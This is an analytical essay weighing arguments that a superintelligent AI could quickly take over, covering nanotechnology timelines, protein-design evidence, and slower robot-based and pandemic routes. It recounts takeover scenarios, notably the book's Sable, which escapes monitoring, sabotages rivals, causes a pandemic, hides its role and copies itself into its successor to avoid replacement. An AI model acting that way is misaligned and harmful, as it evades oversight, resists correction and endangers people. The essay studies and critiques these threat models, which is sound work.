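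Yudkowsky and Soares give their own answer in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare the limit that experiments impose to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours of travel on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the whole trip still takes 72 minutes, which is only two and a half times as fast.

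The same arithmetic makes the original timetable hard to meet. Suppose titotal's guess of 60 years is right for human researchers, and a tenth of that time is physical work that nobody can speed up. Even an AI that thought infinitely fast would still need six years. To finish within a week, it would have to reduce that physical work to about 1/3,000 of the 60 years.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that thinking can reduce the physical work too. A better reasoner might find the answer in old data and skip the test. It might run many quick, unreliable tests at once instead of one slow, reliable one. It might order a single bacterium carrying the genes for every drug it wants to study, so that one delivery replaces dozens. Or it might build a device that functions under any of its ten best guesses about how nature works.

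These methods are sensible, and human scientists already use most of them, but it is unclear how much they can establish. Yudkowsky and Soares cite general relativity, which careful thinkers could recognise as correct before the eclipse observations of 1919 because it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. But astronomers had measured that orbit thoroughly, whereas the data on mechanosynthesis are thin and calculations about it have sometimes been wrong. A superintelligence could perhaps calculate the answer correctly, but nobody has shown that the existing data are enough for it to check that answer.

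Their other example is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule after researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years. This shows that clever people can relieve a bottleneck once they concentrate on it, but they did so with improved methods and equipment that somebody first had to develop. The example is good evidence that decades of work might shrink to years, but it gives little support to the idea that they might shrink to days.

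### What AI has done for protein design

Protein folding is the best historical evidence for Yudkowsky's position. In the 2022 post, he recalled critics asking how even a superintelligence could solve it without planet-sized supercomputers, and said he hears this less since AlphaFold 2. This is a strong reply to the argument from intractable equations. Nobody can calculate exactly how every atom in a folding protein moves, but AlphaFold 2 found a usable shortcut that didn't require it. A superintelligence might find similar shortcuts for other molecules.

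AlphaFold 2 learned its short cut from more than 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over about half a century. Nobody has comparable data for reactive tools pressed against surfaces, so an AI looking for a similar short cut might first have to run a very large number of experiments. AlphaFold 2 therefore weakens the claim that the problem is too hard to compute, but it does little to weaken the claim about laboratory time.

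More recent work gives a rough measure of how much testing is still needed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes proteins that the company's general-purpose models designed by reasoning and writing code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), gives the laboratory results. GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind to five target proteins, and specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose candidates for testing. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9 per cent) bound their targets, including at least one for each target. RFdiffusion, an older specialised program, achieved 19 per cent in its original paper, though in a separate experiment.

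The models did much better when they started from antibodies that already worked. They redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), and 128 of the 182 new versions bound their targets. Of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies, 179 still bound their targets.

If each design succeeds or fails independently, a laboratory that tests 26 designs at an 11 per cent success rate has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one binder, so one round of testing would usually be enough. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view that better design shortens the experimental phase.

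The same figure is far too low for a plan that skips testing. The story's first nanosystem would need several new proteins that work together. If it needed ten, each with an 11 per cent chance of working, an untested set would succeed about once in four billion attempts. For even odds, each protein would need a 93 per cent chance of working. A superintelligence would presumably design far better proteins than GPT-6.2, and it could test the parts separately before combining them, but the one-week timetable allows at most two rounds of tests.

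OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* calls computer-only evaluations of protein models "often of limited value", because better scores may not mean better results in the real world. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) says AI had advanced more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because biology depends on laboratory work. The evidence so far is that AI has greatly sped up protein design, but people still have to make the molecules to find out which ones work.

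### Can anyone test the claim?

If defenders can replace every refuted example with another, it is hard to see what evidence could count against them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, make a similar complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, where they call the work of Yudkowsky and Soares "fundamentally untestable". Their main target is the claim that AIs will develop alien motives, and they don't discuss nanotechnology. They ask that predictions about superintelligence follow from a theory that has evidence behind it and also predicts something about earlier systems. They don't demand evidence from an existing superintelligence.

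That is a fair standard, and it applies to claims about power as well as claims about motives. One commenter on the essay replied that logical and structural arguments remain valid even when the danger would appear only in very capable systems. This is true, but a valid argument still needs true premises. "A much better thinker will find some way to win" is a premise about the physical world, and it could be false.

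A better reply is that researchers can already test parts of the claim with weaker AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares think building nanotechnology is "mostly like a cognitive challenge". If so, as AI models improve, they should need fewer rounds of experiment to produce a working molecule, and then a working system of several molecules. OpenAI's results are one early measurement of this kind. If several generations of much better models still needed as many rounds as before, that would count heavily against their view.

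To examine the timetable directly, Epoch AI proposes that a researcher define one technology precisely, state how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what equipment they control, and then estimate how long the AIs would need to develop it. The researcher can begin with a billion AIs that only match the best human experts. This is Epoch AI's answer to the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence, any more than a beginner can predict a grandmaster's moves. If these AIs could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter AIs surely could too.

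Such an estimate would make "lower bound" meaningful as a claim about what can be built in a given time, as well as about what physics allows. If it suggested that the expert-level AIs would fail, smarter ones might still succeed, but defenders would have to say what additional ability would let them. According to Epoch AI, almost nobody has attempted such estimates. For now the lower bound on what a superintelligence could build in a few years is a guess, and informed guesses differ widely, as the estimates from titotal and Kokotajlo show.

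The illustration claim doesn't depend on the result of that estimate. But a defender who gives up nanotechnology and still concludes that people get only one attempt needs to describe another route to takeover, including how long it would take and who would notice.

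## Takeover without nanotechnology: are the other routes slower and easier to resist?

Defenders often answer doubts about one route to takeover by saying that an AI has many others and needs only one. In *Resources for Part II*, an online companion to the second part of their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that any single path, described in detail, is very unlikely. They think the outcome is still predictable because "many paths lead to the same destination".

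People call an argument of this kind "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several things would be enough. The word is confusing because Yudkowsky's colleagues also use it for other claims. Soares's 2022 post *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* lists things that must go right for humanity to survive, such as researchers solving the technical problem in time and a leading company being able to tell a real solution from a fake one. In the comments, titotal objected that the post assumes the AI's victory without stating it as a premise. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, uses the word for the claim that AI could quickly outperform people in science and engineering, since any of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. Both claims could be true even if AI had few ways to turn better thinking into control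 of the physical world.

Having many routes helps less if they can all fail for the same reason. If four independent routes each had, hypothetically, a 30 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 76 per cent. Now suppose that all four need the same condition, which holds with 40 per cent probability, and that each route then works 75 per cent of the time. Each route still has a 30 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only about 40 per cent. Ten independent routes would raise the total to 97 per cent, but with the shared condition it could never pass 40 per cent, however many routes were added. Soares makes a similar concession about his own list, writing that its items are correlated and that humanity's chances are therefore better than the product of the separate probabilities.

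The other routes may all depend on machines that can replace human labour. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI without robots could destroy humanity and itself, or rule over people who keep working for it, but could not run a world without people. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, reached a similar view in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team examined nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and found that an AI would have great difficulty causing human extinction by any of them, though they could not rule it out. They concluded that an AI would fail unless it had extinction as its objective, controlled the relevant physical systems, got human help while hiding its actions, and could carry on without people afterwards.

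The condition therefore applies to every route in which the AI kills everyone and survives, but not to a takeover that leaves people alive and working, which would still be a catastrophe. The 40 per cent in the example also can't stay fixed, because companies are trying to build labour-replacing machines for their own reasons. If they eventually succeed, the condition delays these routes but doesn't rule them out.

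### The book's three-year takeover

SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* outlines the book's Part II scenario, in which atomically precise manufacturing plays no role until the ending. An AI called Sable escapes onto computers that its makers don't monitor. It earns and steals money, manipulates people and sabotages rival AI projects, but it can't reach some military laboratories. Worried about the AIs they may produce, it causes a pandemic that looks like a researcher's mistake and leaves people dependent on its help for treatment. Within six months a tenth of humanity has died. Resistance to automation disappears because so many workers are missing, and factories start making humanoid robots to replace the dead.

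For about three years Sable needs human workers, so it keeps enough of them alive. It works out how to make itself superintelligent only after that, and then develops molecular nanotechnology in roughly a week. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* explains that the last chapter shows a best guess about technology near its physical limits. Humanity has already lost control by that stage. If nanotechnology proved impossible, Sable would have to keep building robots until it could spare the last workers, but people would be no better placed to stop it.

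*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says that the story deliberately uses "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario". The company could instead have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could then have skipped to the last chapter. But in that shorter version Sable would become superintelligent before the robots existed, and would again need nanotechnology, or something like it, to do without people. The story avoids that need by including three slow years.

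Those years also give people many chances to catch the AI. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that Sable must carry out twenty secret operations and that each has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one exposes it is 64 per cent. In the book, Sable has several alternatives at many of the steps, which helps when an attempt merely fails, but an attempt that exposes Sable can ruin the alternatives as well.

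### Outnumbered by human-level AIs

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, that an AI would not need to be superintelligent to take over. Developing an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Using a colleague's estimates, he calculates that whoever built the first human-level AI, in about 2036, could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each.

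The obvious defence is to switch off the servers. Karnofsky answers that the AIs would look for a base where nobody could switch them off. They might persuade or threaten people into renting property for them, or make a company's computers appear to be doing ordinary work. From such a base they could build factories and military equipment.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist, replied to this in the comments on an article in his newsletter, Understanding AI. He imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million workers, and asked what it would do. It would need a permit to build a large factory almost anywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The factory's workers would guess what they were building, and some would tell the government. On a remote island, the AI would first have to build ports and airports, which might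 take years and would attract attention. Small secret workshops could produce light weapons but not the heavy equipment needed to win a global war. Lee concluded that any non-state group attempting this, superintelligent or not, would "get noticed and stopped" long before it threatened the world.

This is a strong objection to an AI that starts with nothing and builds its own army. In Karnofsky's main scenario, however, people do most of the building. They put AIs to work throughout the economy, and perhaps in charge of robots, drones and military aircraft, because it is profitable. Replying in the same discussion, the writer, apparently Lee again, accepts that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. The writer recommends keeping AI away from weapons and other key infrastructure, but admits that people may lack the foresight and discipline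 to do so.

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the temptation to build an economy of AI-controlled robots will be very strong. A summary of an interview with him, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, describes superintelligences in a data centre controlling robots that weld, screw and build. Before there are enough robots, the AIs might coach unskilled workers through the same tasks by phone. Whoever first built such an economy would gain enormous economic and military advantages, so rivals would feel they had to follow. Kokotajlo expects AI takeover and human extinction to come next by default, and gives a good outcome a roughly 25 to 30 per cent chance.

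| Route | Speed | What the AI must hide | When it can do without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, then robots (the 2025 book) | About three years | Its escape, its sabotage and its part in the pandemic | Near the end |
| Hundreds of millions of human-level AIs (Karnofsky) | No date given, but long enough to win a base and equip it | Its intentions and the purpose of the base | Once it has enough robots |
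| Robots run the economy and armed forces first (Kokotajlo) | Years or decades of building, then perhaps a quick takeover | Its intentions | Before the takeover starts |

All three take far longer than the week in Yudkowsky's 2008 story. They also differ in how much the AI has to conceal. Where people build the machines themselves, anyone can see the factories, and the AIs have to hide only what they will do once they control the factories.

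### How soon could AI do without people?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems that could keep their own population growing if every human died. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) called such systems plausible within five to ten years. She later debated the date with Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*. Cotra thinks they will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee's median is fifty years, with less than a 10 per cent chance that they arrive within twenty years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that they never do.

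Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects that software is more of a limit than hardware, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars, and AI is improving quickly. Lee thinks hardware is a serious problem too. He notes that human hands are full of touch sensors and can apply just the right force, and that a human body can work for decades and heal itself. He recalls visiting a company six years earlier whose delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels, already worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere.

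Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* gives figures that could support either of them. It estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and output was doubling every six months. If that continued, annual output would pass 100 million in a little over six years. But Epoch AI warns that this growth starts from a tiny and unusual base. Output of robotic arms, a much more mature product, was about 570,000 and doubling only every eight years, so it would reach only about a million over the same period. Both trends come from industries run by people, and Epoch AI does not model an expansion directed by a superintelligence.

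Counting robots also leaves out repairs. Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor wears out. Ten million such robots would need more than 500 million repairs a year. He thinks companies will therefore prefer cheap, specialised machines that do 95 to 99 per cent of a job, with a person nearby to do the rest. An economy automated this way could collapse without people, even if it were very productive.

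Another difficulty is knowing how to run the chip plants. Lee thinks that if everyone in the industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, it might take decades to restart the world's plants, because so much of the work depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs to do this work because it is profitable, and that more capable AIs could learn the rest by trial and error. An AI planning to kill everyone could also wait until it had run the plants successfully for some years, though this would slow it down further.

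Cotra relies mostly on robots, but she also thinks superintelligent systems might direct laboratory work that leads to small, partly biological replicators. She thinks it is hard to argue that the probability of this is very low. Lee agrees that enough smart AI would probably find a way, but thinks it might take decades. Doubts about nanotechnology therefore count somewhat against an early date, even in a forecast based mostly on robots.

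Even Cotra's ten years is about 500 times as long as the week in the 2008 story. The delay weakens Yudkowsky's argument that an AI with a lead of a few hours could shut down its rivals for good, because over several years competitors can catch up, and people can use other AIs to look for intruders and improve their defences. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among companies and governments is no protection if the AIs side with one another against people. But he asks readers to assume that they would, and doesn't argue for it in this essay. Without that assumption, an AI on a slow route has to contend with other AIs that might expose it, as well as with people.

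### Why slow routes may still succeed

More time helps people only if they notice the danger and are still willing and able to act. Karnofsky compares the AIs to a population that rebels against its government only when it has a real chance of winning. Until then, most of the AIs would behave well, and people would respond by giving them more to do. He expects some warning signs, and there might be scattered incidents, but he doesn't expect such incidents to make the world stop using AI.

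Warnings also have to reach the people who could act on them. Suppose an AI agent broke into a government database and its developer took three months to tell the government. That delay is much longer than Yudkowsky's entire 2008 timetable. But such a case wouldn't show that an AI can hide from its own developer, nor would it show how governments would react to an AI that was openly gathering power. One break-in is also much easier to overlook than a worldwide programme of robot building.

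People might also see what AIs are doing and not want to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such a future in *Why did you pick this setup?*, where AIs take over more and more of the economy without any sudden breakthrough. The AIs often do things that nobody quite intended, but people find workarounds and life is mostly fine. Then, on an ordinary day, the world passes the point at which the AIs could cut people out if they acted together. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* likewise expects that humanity could lose control through either a quick "rogue AI" event or "gradual disempowerment". In the gradual case, AIs much weaker than a superintelligence might displace people before any human or AI had learned to build a nanofactory.

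Waiting is risky for the AI too. Its developers may retrain it or replace it with a successor that has different goals, and a rival may act first. In the book, Sable deals with the threat from its developers by secretly putting its own design into the company's next model, and it causes the pandemic partly because it fears a rival will act first. A group of AIs that waited together would have to keep their plan secret through years of retraining and replacement, and a single confession could expose it. Waiting therefore works best for AIs that don't need a plan until the opportunity arrives, and monitoring would have less to find in those AIs.

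How long people could resist depends partly on how many of them the AIs need. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AIs running takes tens of millions of people, though nobody has done the detailed count she wants. While the number is that large, a general refusal to work would stop the machines. If it fell to a few thousand, an AI could perhaps get by with people it had threatened or won over. Lee doubts the number could fall that far before robots replaced people entirely, because the remaining jobs are scattered across the world, in mines, in crawl spaces and up telephone poles. But he thinks an AI could use cameras and earpieces to manage a whole society of willing people a decade or more before robots could do all the work themselves.
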